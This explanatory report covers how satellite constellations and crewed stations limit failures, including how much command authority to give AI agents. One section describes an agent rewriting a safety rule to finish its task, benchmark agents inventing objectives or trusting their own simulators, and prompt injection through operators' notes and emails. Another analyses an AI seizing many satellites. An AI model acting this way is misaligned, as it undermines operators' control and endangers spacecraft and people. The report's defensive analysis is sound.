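A mobile network with quartz or rubidium clocks of this quality would need a second source of time during an interruption as long as Galileo's. Better clocks cost far more, which matters to a company with thousands of base stations. A backup clock helps only if the equipment can detect when to switch to it. In 2016 the signal was present but wrong, so equipment that relied on it would have set an accurate clock to the wrong time.

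Airliners can continue without satellite navigation by using inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own motion, and radio beacons on the ground. Some satellite-guided approaches become unavailable, and air traffic controllers lose the positions that aircraft broadcast from GPS. Controllers then have to rely on radar and may space aircraft further apart. This would probably cause delays and a heavier workload, with more danger where radar and beacons are scarce. Neither the Galileo nor the GPS failure tested this. Starlink had equipped more than 1,400 commercial aircraft by the end of 2025, mainly to give passengers internet access.

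Communication is harder to replace in remote places. When a submarine cable to Nome, Alaska, broke in January 2025 and weather prevented repairs for months, Starlink kept the town's critical infrastructure connected. Starlink also connects 600 clinics in Zambia, and telephone companies in several countries use it to link their base stations. In many of these places it began as a backup or an improvement, but where it has become the only connection, it needs a backup too. Starlink grew from 4.4 million subscribers in 2024 to 10.3 million in March 2026, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), so a repeat of the July outage would affect many more people.

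A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International estimated that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. This widely quoted figure is an average over the month and is a poor guide to the cost of an outage of a few hours, which backup clocks would partly cover. It also does not apply to the 2016 error, which left positioning intact.

### Limiting how far a fault can spread

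The simplest remedy is to check data before sending them. A program that rejected any reference time in the past would have stopped the GPS error on the ground. Kovach and colleagues recommend such checks, along with better monitoring. The second GPS satellite received the flawed data more than 12 minutes after the first, so an automatic check within ten minutes of the first broadcast could have confined the error to one satellite.

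A staged update uses such gaps deliberately. An operator might send new software to 10 satellites, then 100, then 1,000, then the rest of a 10,000-satellite fleet, waiting a day between stages. If a flaw disables each updated satellite with a probability of 1 per cent per day, the first group has only a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. The group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance, and the group of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal it, disabling about ten satellites in the process. A flaw triggered by a certain date would pass every stage, so engineers should also run the software in a simulator with the clock set forward.

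Each satellite should keep the old software version and return to it automatically unless it receives confirmation within a set time that the new one works. This protects the fleet even if the update has disabled the radio. Storing the old version takes some memory, and staging updates delays urgent security repairs.

Ground software needs the same treatment, but small trials can miss faults that appear only under full load. The Starlink failure seems to have been one of these, since the system overloaded while distributing traffic. SpaceX has not said publicly whether it staged that upgrade. A realistic trial would have to move a whole region's traffic to the new software while the old software kept running elsewhere.

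Permanently running different software within one fleet gives stronger protection. Suppose half the satellites run version A and half run version B, and each version has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of failing everywhere. The chance of losing at least half the fleet roughly doubles, to 1 in 500. If 5 per cent of the failures are common to both versions, the chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000. This is a good trade-off for an internet service if the two halves are mixed evenly, because customers would still have a connection, though a slower one. The working satellites could also steer around the disabled ones.

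Having two teams write separate programs is expensive, because the operator must test and maintain both. The benefit also shrinks if both teams work from the same mistaken specification. A second neural network takes little extra work to train, but two networks trained in the same simulator with the same reward may share their worst errors. A written control law would usually be a better second version than another network.

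Separate ground sites protect against fire and power cuts, but they also need separate configurations to protect against a bad upgrade. An operator should upgrade one site and run the service from it for some weeks before upgrading the other. This means paying for two complete sites, which will often differ and so be harder to switch between. Regular rehearsals would show whether staff can still switch between them.

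Manual operation can rescue a small fleet. GPS operators normally update about 1.25 satellites an hour, but on 26 January 2016 they corrected 15 in about 90 minutes. At that pace, reloading the 11,177 active Starlink satellites would take 47 days. For a large constellation, people can realistically rehearse only the decisions, such as when to stop an update and which satellites to recover first. A simple recovery program on separate computers has to carry them out.

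Customers can also protect themselves by buying a second connection that doesn't share the first one's control software, as ThousandEyes advises. Some won't think the second connection is worth the money. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that the military accepts Starlink's vulnerabilities because of the coverage it provides.

### When several operators share one AI model

Galileo's failure did little harm because GPS did not fail with it. Different organisations run the two systems with different software. AI could weaken this protection if operators bought the same model to diagnose faults, prepare uploads or steer satellites. The Aerospace Corporation and Google are already working on AI to resolve satellite anomalies, and one successful tool could serve many fleets.

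A supplier that changed a model shared by several fleets could alter how they all behave on the same day, even if each operator rolled out its own software in careful stages. Adapting the model to each fleet might not remove errors the model had already learned. Using one copy to check another would also be unreliable, because both might accept the same wrong number.

More operators would test a shared model, and a correction made for one would help all of them, but the model would have to be much more reliable to be as safe as separate ones. Suppose two navigation services each fail with probability 0.001, and 5 per cent of each service's failures have a cause that also disables the other. Under the beta-factor model, they fail together with a probability of about 5 in 100,000. If both depended completely on one model, it would have to fail with a probability of no more than 5 in 100,000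 to be equally safe. That is one-twentieth of either service's original failure probability, and a few years of operation without failure could not demonstrate it.

Operators can still use the same model for advice if they keep the final checks separate. Each operator would need to hold its own fixed copy of the model, decide for itself when to update it, and test every upload with conventional software that the model's supplier did not write.

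## AI agents, intruders and the authority to command

In January 2016, operators sent wrong data to 15 GPS satellites through routine uploads. A mistaken AI agent or an intruder could send a harmful command the same way. Whether a satellite executes it depends on command authority, which is the power to make a spacecraft execute a given command, together with the rules on who or what holds that power.

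### From plan to execution

A command usually passes through five steps.

1. Planning. Operators or planning software decide what the satellite should do and write a list of timed commands.
2. Review. Software compares the commands with the satellite's limits and may run them in a simulator. A person then approves the important ones.
3. Signing and encryption. A ground computer adds a code that proves where the command came from. It may also scramble the command so that outsiders can't read it.
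4. Uplink. An antenna transmits the command. Many operators rent antennas from other companies.
5. Execution. The satellite checks the code and carries out the command, at once or at a set time. Its telemetry shows the operators what happened.

The code in the third step is a tag, which the ground computer calculates as

tag = F(key, counter, command).

F is a cryptographic function, the key is a secret number that the satellite also holds, and the counter goes up with every command. The satellite calculates the tag itself and rejects the command if its result differs from the tag it received. An attacker who guesses a 128-bit tag has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. The counter lets the satellite reject a genuine command that an attacker has recorded and sent again later.

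A valid authentication tag proves only that someone with access to the key released the command. Hitomi's thruster table would have passed an authentication check even with its six wrong minus signs.

### Where AI agents enter

AI agents mostly work on the first two steps, or on the telemetry that comes back after the last. The Aerospace Corporation and Google are developing a tool to analyze that telemetry. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* describes a proof of concept that combines telemetry, payload status and ground-network data, and looks for unusual patterns as well as readings beyond a fixed limit. The tool advises operators, who choose the response.

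Boeing (2026) has built a prototype that would run on the spacecraft. It detects odd behaviour, runs self-checks and suggests fixes. Boeing wants future systems to act when the link to the ground is slow, jammed or lost, but only by taking safe steps that engineers wrote beforehand.

Advanced Space (2024) used CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft near the Moon, to test a neural network that plans manoeuvres, calculating and validating them without human involvement. An operator can let software calculate a manoeuvre without giving it the much greater power to fire the thrusters. Language models can also influence a spacecraft long before anyone sends a command. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* never commands a vehicle, but it proposes, runs and analyses the experiments that produce and validate controllers. If engineers fly such a controller, a mistake in those experiments can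 affect how the spacecraft behaves.

An adviser also gains real power if operators approve its proposals out of habit. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the harmful commands, one reaches the satellites about every 50 days. If months of correct proposals make the reviewers careless and they catch only half, one gets through about every ten days.

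### How well language models have done

*AstroAgentBench*, the most systematic test of planning, gave each of five agents 35 cases across seven kinds of task, with two hours per case. Separate software then recalculated whether each plan was physically possible and how much it achieved. The table shows average scores for two of the tasks: scheduling a week of communication passes, and stereo imaging (photographing the same place from different angles).

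| Model in the agent | Possible plans, of 35 | Communication score | Stereo imaging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 69 | 69 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 66 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 60 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 60 | 19 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 38 | 0 |
| Best conventional methods | – | 62 | 96 |

The best agents already beat conventional methods at scheduling communication. But in stereo imaging, Kimi K2.6 produced plans that broke no rules yet achieved almost nothing, because its pictures often did not overlap properly. An operator who checked only whether the plans were possible would have approved them. Newer models may well do better, but even if 35 out of 35 plans were possible, the failure rate could still be as high as 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

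Tests of language models as pilots are smaller. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (2025) used a spaceflight game in which one craft pursues another. GPT-3.5, an early model, was unusable because it too often wrote faulty function calls that ended or froze the run. Extra training on the task cut the rate of these failures to nearly zero. A model can still fly badly when every call is written correctly, and the paper also reports a problem with overshooting.

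*SpaceMind* (2026) put an agent in control of a real robot that moved around satellite mock-ups in a laboratory. The agent succeeded in all six rendezvous runs and in four of six runs where it had to find the target first. In one of six inspection runs, the robot hit the mock-up after 15 steps of only 10 to 20 centimetres each. Enforcing a minimum distance from the mock-up would have prevented the collision, but limiting the size of each step would not.

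One agent has run in orbit, a small language model on a computer mounted outside the International Space Station (Mousist, 2025, *ASTREA*). A separate learned controller managed the computer's temperature by slowing down or switching off some of its processor cores. The language model could change only one setting, how much the controller experimented with new actions. The model sometimes took about ten minutes to answer, and the computer spent only 45 minutes of each orbit in sunlight. This delay caused problems until Mousist matched the timing of the model's advice to the orbit. The system then broke its temperature limits less often than the controller did alone.

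Mousist describes the model's output as recommendations, but the controller applied each one immediately without human review, so in practice the model was making the changes itself, within very tight limits. Its tools could set the value only between 0.05 and 0.8, and a bad choice could at worst disturb one experimental computer.

### An agent that errs or exceeds its task

Some of the agents' mistakes in the benchmark runs would matter in a control room. The MiniMax agent sometimes relied on a simulator it had written even after its results conflicted with the official checking software's. The Claude agent sometimes planned for an objective it had invented instead of the real one. Some stereo imaging errors came from an ambiguous plus-or-minus convention in the instructions, and human engineers also easily get such conventions wrong.

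An agent can also go beyond its task to achieve its goal. If an operator asks it to restore a satellite's camera and a low-battery rule keeps the camera off, the agent could change the rule to complete the job. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside organisations' computer systems without permission. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent with access to telemetry will stay out of the command system just because nobody told it to go there. The network has to prevent the agent from reaching that system.

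### An agent misled by false data

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. An anomaly agent might read procedures, engineers' notes, emails from other operators and close-approach warnings. An attacker who can write in any of these might hide an instruction there, such as to treat a reaction wheel as broken and switch it off. The attacker would need neither the satellite's key nor a password to the command system, because the operator's own staff and computers would release the command.

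Limiting an agent's inputs leaves less room for a hidden instruction. The model in ASTREA, for example, received only a few numbers at a time. But an attacker can still change those numbers. If a stored temperature is changed from 20 to 80 degrees, an agent that follows its instructions correctly may recommend shutting down healthy equipment. The best protection is for conventional software to fetch the important readings again from their source and check the proposed command against them. This fails if the source is wrong, so it works best with two sensors that measure different things.

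### An intruder who takes or blocks control

The largest known attack on a satellite network took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia broke into the ground network of KA-SAT, an internet satellite run by the American company Viasat. They entered through a badly configured private connection at a management centre in Turin and used the network's own management commands to disable tens of thousands of customers' modems, but the satellite kept working. The Space Review's *Debris with telemetry* points out that the attack produced no debris only because it targeted modems.

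The attack shows that one break-in can affect many devices when they all trust the same central system. Commanding the satellite would normally require separate keys, so the attack isn't evidence that the hackers could have done so.

The same article argues that attackers don't need to command a satellite to make it dangerous. Taking control requires valid or forged keys, but an attacker can leave the satellite unable to avoid a collision just by blocking the owner's commands. The article lists old weaknesses that make either attack easier: poor encryption, commands that require only one proof of identity, unsigned software updates and the lack of a second command path.

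How much easier it is to block commands than to take control depends on how long the block must last. Jamming a radio link requires no cryptographic keys, but a jammer on the ground can affect a satellite in low orbit only while it is overhead, for about ten minutes at a time. Blocking a whole constellation for days would require jammers around the world or a break-in to the shared ground software. In the article's scenario, an intruder spends 13 weeks inside the operators' systems and installs altered propulsion software that rejects every manoeuvre command. An intruder who can change the satellites' software could take control of them almost as easily as block commands this way.

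The scenario also exaggerates the speed of the damage. In it, 200 satellites stop manoeuvring, the first collision follows within a day, and a runaway chain of collisions starts within three days. According to the formula behind the CRASH Clock, 200 disabled satellites in the crowded shell near 550 kilometres would have a potential collision with each other about once in ten years. Collisions with debris would shorten that interval, but working satellites could steer around the disabled ones. An attacker would have to disable thousands of satellites to make a collision likely within days.

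### What an AI could do with hundreds of satellites

In the most extreme case, a highly capable AI breaks into many operators' systems and uses their satellites for its own ends. An August 2026 analysis of this case concludes that the AI could easily disrupt life on Earth but could not gain lasting control through satellites alone.

The analysis assumes an AI far better than people at all intellectual work. It controls several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators, but no well-protected military ones. It can do simple things on the internet, such as writing to people or trading shares. It has no robots, factories or human helpers on the ground.

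Such an AI might disturb navigation and timing signals, cut off regions that depend on satellite links, and replace television broadcasts. It could also combine images and radio measurements from many satellites to discover secrets, then use them for blackmail or profit. But every open attack would help governments identify the satellites it controlled. They could shut down the ground stations, repair the weakness or, as a last resort, shoot satellites down. Less than 5 per cent of the world's communication goes through satellites, and many services have backups on the ground. The AI's position would only get worse, because its opponents could replace lost satellites and it could not.

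The part about navigation is the weakest, because GPS is a military system and the assumptions exclude military systems. Commercial satellites would need suitable transmitters to imitate GPS signals, and most were not built for that.

One reply is that an AI with these abilities would hardly limit itself to space. It could use the same skills to attack power grids and banks, and satellite images would make those attacks more effective. This is consistent with the analysis, which treats satellites mainly as a way to strengthen other attacks. Another reply is that governments might not notice the attack and so couldn't shut it down. For months, the AI could waste a little of each satellite's propellant or keep the satellites' sensors slightly misaligned.

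For satellite engineering, the most important objection is that lasting damage doesn't require lasting control. An AI that controlled a fleet for a day could set up collisions at an altitude of 900 kilometres, and the fragments would stay in orbit for decades after the AI was defeated. Countermeasures could add to the harm, since shooting down a satellite creates debris and shutting down its ground stations leaves it without commands. The analysis makes a good case that satellites are a poor means of ruling the Earth, but its claim that losing control of them would do only temporary harm is much weaker.

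### Containing command authority

An agent can do useful work without a signing key. It can queue its proposals for a separate computer, which it cannot change, to check and sign. A confused or misled agent then can't send anything by itself. The separation achieves nothing if that computer signs whatever arrives, and a harmful command that passes every check still goes out. The Space Review also recommends that the operator withhold at least one proof of identity from any rented ground station, and that satellites accept only signed software, although in its own scenario the satellites' update system had signed the altered software.

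Irreversible commands, such as deorbiting a satellite, replacing its basic software or making a large burn, need a second barrier. The satellite itself should reject them unless they carry authentication tags made with two keys, each held by a different person, so that one stolen password or one dishonest employee isn't enough. Suppose each person overlooks one harmful command in 20. Both will overlook only one in 400 if they judge independently, but the rate may be close to one in 20 again if they rely on the same wrong summary from an AI agent. At least one of them should therefore check the telemetry without the agent's help.

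Two people can't practically approve each of Starlink's 975 avoidance manoeuvres a day, so small burns need to be exempt, up to a limit enforced on board the satellite. If a satellite may change its speed by 5 centimetres per second a day without a second approval, it can still make several ordinary avoidance burns. Under that limit, an intruder could change its average altitude by only about 90 metres a day and would take a long time to use up its fuel. But the same 5 centimetres per second shifts the satellite's position along its path by about 13 kilometres within a day, more than enough to steer it into another satellite. The satellite must therefore also check each burn against the predicted paths of nearby objects, and this check fails if the intruder can falsify the predictions.

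Limiting the rate of commands protects the fleet as a whole. If the signing computer releases no more than 100 software updates an hour, an attack on 11,177 satellites takes almost five days, and operators have a chance to stop it after the first few hundred. An attacker can get around the limit by installing software that does nothing until a set date. The limit also delays urgent repairs, as staged updates do.

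An independent command receiver gives operators a second way to send commands to a spacecraft. It should have its own antenna, key and simple electronics, and accept only a few commands, such as restarting the main computer, restoring the original software or cutting power to the thrusters. This would help after an attack on the main command path, or after an accident like the one that switched off Otter 24C's radio. It would also have let controllers stop DART. It doesn't help if an attacker jams both receivers, and anyone who steals the second key could send those commands too.

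A satellite can also act by itself when contact is lost. Each valid command restarts a timer, and if the timer runs out, the satellite switches to its other receiver and later restores its old software. An intruder's commands would restart an ordinary timer too, so only a regular signal authenticated with a separate key should restart it. A short timer causes needless interruptions whenever a ground station fails, while a long one leaves the satellite out of reach for days. Because a jammer can make the timer run out, the response itself has to be safe, so the satellite should keep avoiding collisions and should not deorbit.

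Logs don't stop a harmful command, but they help people discover and reverse it. Each entry can include a short digital fingerprint of the one before:

fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint, new entry).

Each entry in the agent's log has a fingerprint, computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint by a function whose output changes completely if the input is altered. An agent that rewrote an old entry would have to change every later fingerprint too, and the latest one would then no longer match a copy kept on a computer outside the agent's reach. The log should record what the agent received and what it did. The agent's own explanation of its reasons is less useful because it may be wrong. A log can't show that a sensor reading was false when it arrived, and it can't prevent harm unless someone reads it in time.

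Some decisions may be too urgent to involve two people. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* imagines an early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit with only seconds to escape an approaching threat. Most of the delay would come from people on the ground needing time to understand the situation and decide, not from the quarter-second signal round trip, to which the article attributes the problem. They can instead decide in advance what the satellite may do by itself. It would be reasonable to let it move away but not use countermeasures against the other craft, since a false alarm would then waste some propellant rather than start a conflict.

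### AstroForge's craft that takes no commands

*Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) reports that the American company plans to have its spacecraft Autonomy-1 complete its whole mission without commands from the ground after it separates from the rocket. The craft will only send data to Earth, so it would have no working command receiver. According to *AstroForge presenta Autonomy-1* (Speroni, 2026), an AI agent called Solo will track the craft's condition and decide what to do next, with conventional physics-based flight software running underneath it. Engineers will watch Solo's decisions but not intervene.

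AstroForge has practical reasons. Contact with deep space needs large antennas, powerful transmitters and very sensitive receivers, and commercial stations mostly serve satellites in geosynchronous orbit or lower. The company explains in *Ground Communications* that joining NASA's Deep Space Network would have taken longer than developing Odin, its previous spacecraft. Gizmodo's *Asteroid Mining Startup Loses Its Spacecraft Somewhere Beyond the Moon* reports that the company built Odin in less than ten months for $3.5 million.

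Odin's loss in 2025 also shows what can go wrong with commands. For the first four hours, a ground antenna had the wrong polarization, so its radio waves were oriented differently from Odin's. No commands reached the craft and no data came back, according to the company's statement in IFLScience's *We Ran Into Some Massive Issues*. The team had tested the antenna on site and never found out why the setting was wrong. Afterwards, they could not tell whether the power amplifier that Odin needed to transmit was on. They sent commands for more than 18 hours a day but saw no further sign that Odin received them.

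A craft that switched on its own amplifier and pursued its mission without waiting would have depended much less on that antenna. It would still have failed if the main fault was on board. A craft without a receiver is also immune to command jamming and intrusion by radio, but not to software tampering before launch.

Because Autonomy-1 has no receiver, nobody can correct it. If its software contained a wrong sign like Hitomi's, engineers could only watch the craft spin up. They could not replace or switch off a faulty version of Solo, or silence a transmitter that disturbed other users. AstroForge's standard spacecraft keeps these options. It can operate for more than a week without contact but still takes software updates by radio, according to SatNow's *AstroForge Advances DeepSpace Bus for Commercial Deep Space Payload Missions*. Autonomy-1 could be just as good a test of Solo if it carried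 a receiver that its operators promised to use only in an emergency.

How serious this is depends on where such a craft flies. If it failed far from other spacecraft, AstroForge would lose its mission and NASA would lose an instrument. In low Earth orbit, a craft that can't receive anything would miss warnings of close approaches, and every other satellite would have to avoid it. A constellation built this way would be much worse, because a fault in the shared software would stay in each satellite until that satellite fell out of orbit.

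AstroForge plans to test Solo first on DeepSpace-2, an asteroid mission. Solo will run in shadow mode, as AFRL's guardrails did, while people command the craft. AstroForge designed DeepSpace-2 to survive the loss of any single computer, sensor, cable or reaction wheel, with two radiation-hardened controllers to keep it powered and transmitting. A second copy of faulty software would not protect the craft from a wrong decision in the same way, because both copies would have the same fault.

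The test will show where Solo and the human operators disagree. But it will never put Solo in a situation created by Solo's own earlier decisions, so it would not reveal an error like the one in the SpaceMind laboratory, where 15 steps, each harmless on its own, added up to a collision. Before the 2027 flight, engineers could start a simulation from each disagreement on DeepSpace-2, leave Solo in control for several weeks of simulated time, and see whether the craft survives.

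## Crewed stations: what automation may do when lives depend on it

A satellite in safe mode can often wait hours while its operators look for the fault. A station's crew can make repairs that a satellite can't make by itself, but they need air, and some faults leave them only minutes to act. The time available largely determines which tasks people must leave to software.

### What software controls, and how long a failure takes to do harm

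| Function | What automation does | Time before a failure endangers the crew | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | Steers the arriving craft | A minute or less near the station | Crew, if they have a working control link |
| Pressure | Measures pressure and sounds the alarm | Minutes to weeks, depending on the hole | Crew, by closing hatches |
| Attitude | Keeps solar panels, radiators and antennas pointed | Minutes if a thruster misfires, usually hours if the station only drifts | Mainly ground controllers |
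| Power and cooling | Runs pumps and switches equipment off in a shortage | Usually hours | Ground controllers and crew |
| Air quality | Adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide | Days | Ground controllers and crew |

Seven people breathe out about seven kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. In 900 cubic metres of air, a little less than the International Space Station (ISS) holds, the gas would take about four days to reach 2 per cent. Oxygen would take about ten days to fall from 21 to 16 per cent. Both times are rough estimates and assume that the fans keep running. Warm breath does not rise in weightlessness, so without fans stale air can collect around a sleeping person much sooner.

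### AI aboard stations in 2025 and 2026

So far, language models have mostly helped crews with paperwork and information. Russia sent GigaChat, a model developed by the bank Sber, to the ISS on 27 November 2025, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026). The model works without a link to the ground and helps prepare the crew's reports. The cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov told the news agency TASS that it also logs radio sessions and drafts messages to Earth. The Russian space agency, Roscosmos, wants to develop it into a full assistant.

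Sergei Krikalev of Roscosmos described the trial to TASS in July 2026 as more of a scientific experiment. After landing that month, Kud-Sverchkov said that the system was not yet a real assistant to the crew, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. The system has to handle technical terms, a mixture of Russian and English, and background noise of about 60 decibels, Ferra.ru reports. A misheard word in a daily report does little harm, but a misheard command to close a valve could be serious. The crew should therefore have to confirm any such command on a screen or with a switch.

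China's Tiangong station has had a language-model assistant called Wukong AI since summer 2025. A neural network has also steered Astrobee, a small free-flying robot, inside the ISS. A wrong command there could at worst make the robot bump into something.

None of these systems has authority over life support, as far as their public descriptions show. There is less evidence for Tiangong, because China publishes less about its station's software.

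Private space stations are still in development, so their designers have time to decide what AI may control. NASA plans to retire the ISS in 2030 and has worked with six companies on possible successors, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. One company, Vast, intends to launch its single-module station Haven-1 in 2027, NASASpaceflight (2026) reports. But CSIS's *NASA Changes Course on Commercial Space Stations* (2026) explains that NASA doubts companies can deliver a working station soon.

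### Nauka: a module that the station could not switch off

On 29 July 2021 a fault in conventional software turned the ISS through one and a half revolutions. The Russian laboratory module Nauka, which weighs about 20 tonnes, had docked at 9:29 a.m. US Eastern time. Its thrusters began to fire about three hours later, while the crew was preparing to open the module's hatch.

Roscosmos blamed a brief software failure that triggered a command to back away from the station, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021). The Moscow Times' *ISS Docking Mishap Could Have Knock-On Effects* (2021) reports Krikalev's statement that the control system had wrongly treated the module as not yet docked. Engineers had made hurried software changes during Nauka's flight to the station. IEEE Spectrum's *Nauka's Troubled Flight* raises the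 question of whether these changes contributed, which the official statements do not settle.

According to Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021), the station began to drift at 12:34, and astronauts reported seeing the thrusters firing. At 12:42 controllers declared a loss of attitude control. Houston handed control to Moscow, and the Russian module Zvezda fired its own thrusters in the opposite direction.

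Zvezda's thrusters were too weak for the job because of where they sat. The turning effect of a thruster is

torque = force × lever arm,

where the lever arm is the distance between the thruster's line of push and the station's centre of mass. Nauka stuck out from the station and had the longer lever arm. The flight director Zebulon Scoville wrote that the ISS had "brought a knife to a gun fight". Controllers then switched to the thrusters of a docked Progress cargo ship, which had more force and a better lever arm.

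Nobody could turn Nauka off, because it had only just docked and the crew and controllers had no command link to it through the station. According to Scoville, they would have had to wait about 70 minutes for the next pass over Russian ground stations. The loss of control lasted 47 minutes.

Odyssey Space Research, which had staff on duty in Houston, reports in *Odyssey Engineers Play Key Role in ISS Recovery* that Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 20 minutes. Controllers could then use Zvezda's thrusters to restore the station's attitude, and had done so by 13:29. Astronomy reports that Nauka had run out of propellant. If so, the crew and controllers only limited the effects of the fault until the tank was empty, and would have had to do so for longer if Nauka had carried more propellant.

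NASA first reported a deviation of 45 degrees, then five days later corrected the figure to about 540 degrees. It maintained that the crew had never been in danger. Scoville was more concerned, because he had never declared a spacecraft emergency before, and he was glad to see all the solar panels and radiators still attached.

The ISS's mass of about 420 tonnes helped limit its rotation to a peak of about half a degree per second. In 1966 a stuck thruster spun the small capsule Gemini 8 at about 300 degrees per second, and one of its two astronauts feared they would pass out. The same push would turn a single-module private station much faster than the ISS, leaving its crew less time to respond.

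A simple switch could have prevented the emergency by cutting power to Nauka's thruster valves when the docking latches closed. The software's mistake would then have had no effect. A station may need a module's thrusters later, so the crew should be able to restore the power, but only by a deliberate action.

### Mir: a collision under manual control

Human control can fail just as badly. On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliev, the commander of the Russian station Mir, steered a seven-tonne Progress cargo ship into the station by remote control. Progress normally docked automatically using Kurs, a Ukrainian radar system. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Russia turned to a manual system called TORU when Kurs became too expensive.

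*Collision in Space*, a human-factors analysis from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how the test deprived Tsibliev of the information he needed. In a March attempt, his video picture had failed and the cargo ship had missed Mir by an estimated 30 to 200 metres. Controllers suspected interference from the Kurs radar and had it switched off for the June test, which also removed the distance and speed readings. Tsibliev had to judge the speed from the size of Mir on a screen. According to NASA's history of the programme, the station looked very similar to the clouds below it.

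He took over at six kilometres, with Progress approaching at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. Controllers had told him to save fuel, which discouraged braking. He noticed the craft was going too fast when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before impact. A cautious American rule allows only 0.25 metres per second at that distance, but Progress averaged more than 4 from there to impact. It hit at about 3 metres per second. Assuming it slowed at a steady rate during that minute, it would have needed 350 to 400 metres to stop.

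According to *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR* (1997), Energia, the company responsible for Mir, mainly blamed the commander, Tsibliev, for not following procedures. That seems too simple, because he had had two days of rest in four months and had last practised on a simulator four months earlier. When other cosmonauts later tried a similar approach in a simulator, some missed the docking port or hit the station, though in many of these trials the craft was harder to control than the real one. NASA's simulations also showed that Progress would have missed Mir if Tsibliev had made no final manoeuvre.

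An automatic braking system could have helped, but it would have needed the same distance and speed readings as a human operator, and controllers had switched those off for the test.

The collision punctured a module called Spektr. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen the impact through a window, so the crew knew which hatch to close. He and the American astronaut Michael Foale first had to clear the cables running through it, cutting some of them. They closed the hatch about 11 minutes after the collision. By one estimate, they would have had to abandon Mir after 28 minutes. SpaceNews reports that sealing off Spektr also cut the station's power by about half.

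### How much time a leak allows

When air escapes through a hole into a vacuum, it reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest point and cannot flow any faster. Engineers call this choked flow. The amount escaping each second is then proportional to the pressure inside, so the time the pressure takes to fall from p₀ to p₁ is

t = V / (C × A × u) × ln(p₀/p₁).

V is the volume of the station and A is the area of the hole. The discharge coefficient, C, accounts for how the hole's edges restrict the flow, and is 0.8 here. For air at 295 kelvin (22 °C), u is about 199 metres per second. The table shows how long the pressure in a 900-cubic-metre station takes to fall from 101 to 70 kilopascals, roughly the air pressure at an altitude of 3,000 metres, if nothing replaces the lost air.

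| Diameter of the hole | Time to 70 kilopascals |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 30 days |
| 1 centimetre | 7 hours |
| 3 centimetres | 49 minutes |
| 6 centimetres | 12 minutes |
| 10 centimetres | 4 minutes |

People can still think and act at 70 kilopascals, though not as well as usual. With a ten-centimetre hole, the pressure would fall to 50 kilopascals about four minutes later. That is comparable to the air pressure at an altitude of 5,500 metres, and is much more dangerous for people who have not adapted to it.

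With a one-centimetre hole, the crew has time to consult the ground and find the leaking module by closing hatches one at a time. ISS crews typically isolate sections of the station to contain a threat, and move to their return vehicles if they cannot, according to NASA's inspector general (NASA OIG, 2024). Mir's crew needed 11 minutes to isolate a leak even though they knew where it was, and a crew that took that long would be too late for any hole wider than about six centimetres.

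Holes of this size are possible. The inspector general reports that shielding protects a segment of the ISS against debris of up to 3 centimetres, while the tracking network follows objects larger than 10 centimetres. An object between those sizes could pierce the shield without warning. At orbital speed, it would usually make a hole wider than itself.

Software can help here without any machine learning. If the pressure p is falling at a rate r, the time left before it reaches a limit p₁ is

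time left = (p/r) × ln(p/p₁).

A ten-centimetre hole lowers the pressure by about 8 kilopascals in the first minute, a drop that any working sensor would detect within seconds. The system could then sound the alarm, show the crew how long they have, and close the ventilation valves between modules.

Closing the hatches automatically is harder to justify. In a 100-cubic-metre module with a ten-centimetre hole, the pressure would fall to 70 kilopascals about 30 seconds after the hatch closed, so anybody still inside would probably die. Cables can also block a hatch, as they did on Mir. Automatic hatches would need clear openings and reliable evidence that nobody was still in the leaking module. Without both, the crew would be safer if they slept near their return vehicles and practised reaching them in the dark.

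### NASA's human-rating requirements

Human rating is NASA's process for deciding whether a spacecraft is safe enough for people. Its standard (NASA, 2023) has no separate rules for machine learning, but many of its requirements would apply to a learned controller in a crewed station.

| Requirement | What it would demand of a learned system |
|---|---|
| No single failure may kill or permanently disable anyone | A backup that takes over when the network gives wrong commands as well as when it stops |
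| The crew must have protection against hazardous software behaviour | A separate way to block or disconnect the network |
| The system must detect faults and announce them | A watchdog that warns the crew before the network's errors become dangerous |
| The crew must be able to override high-level automation | A handover while the station is still controllable |
| The crew must be able to steer the spacecraft manually | A direct connection to the flight controls |
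| The crew must be able to return from orbit without help from Earth | A return vehicle that does not depend on the station's AI |

Emergency equipment does not count towards protection against a single failure, so designers could not justify an unreliable air controller on the grounds that the crew has oxygen masks.

The standard lets engineers decide whether a backup should be a copy of the main system or work differently, but it warns that copies may all fail in conditions nobody expected. The Russian Soyuz capsule has a backup that works differently, a simpler, steeper path back to Earth that it can take if its main attitude control fails. A written control law that backs up a neural network would also need its own computer, sensors and power supply, because two different controllers that share a power cable will both fail if the cable does.

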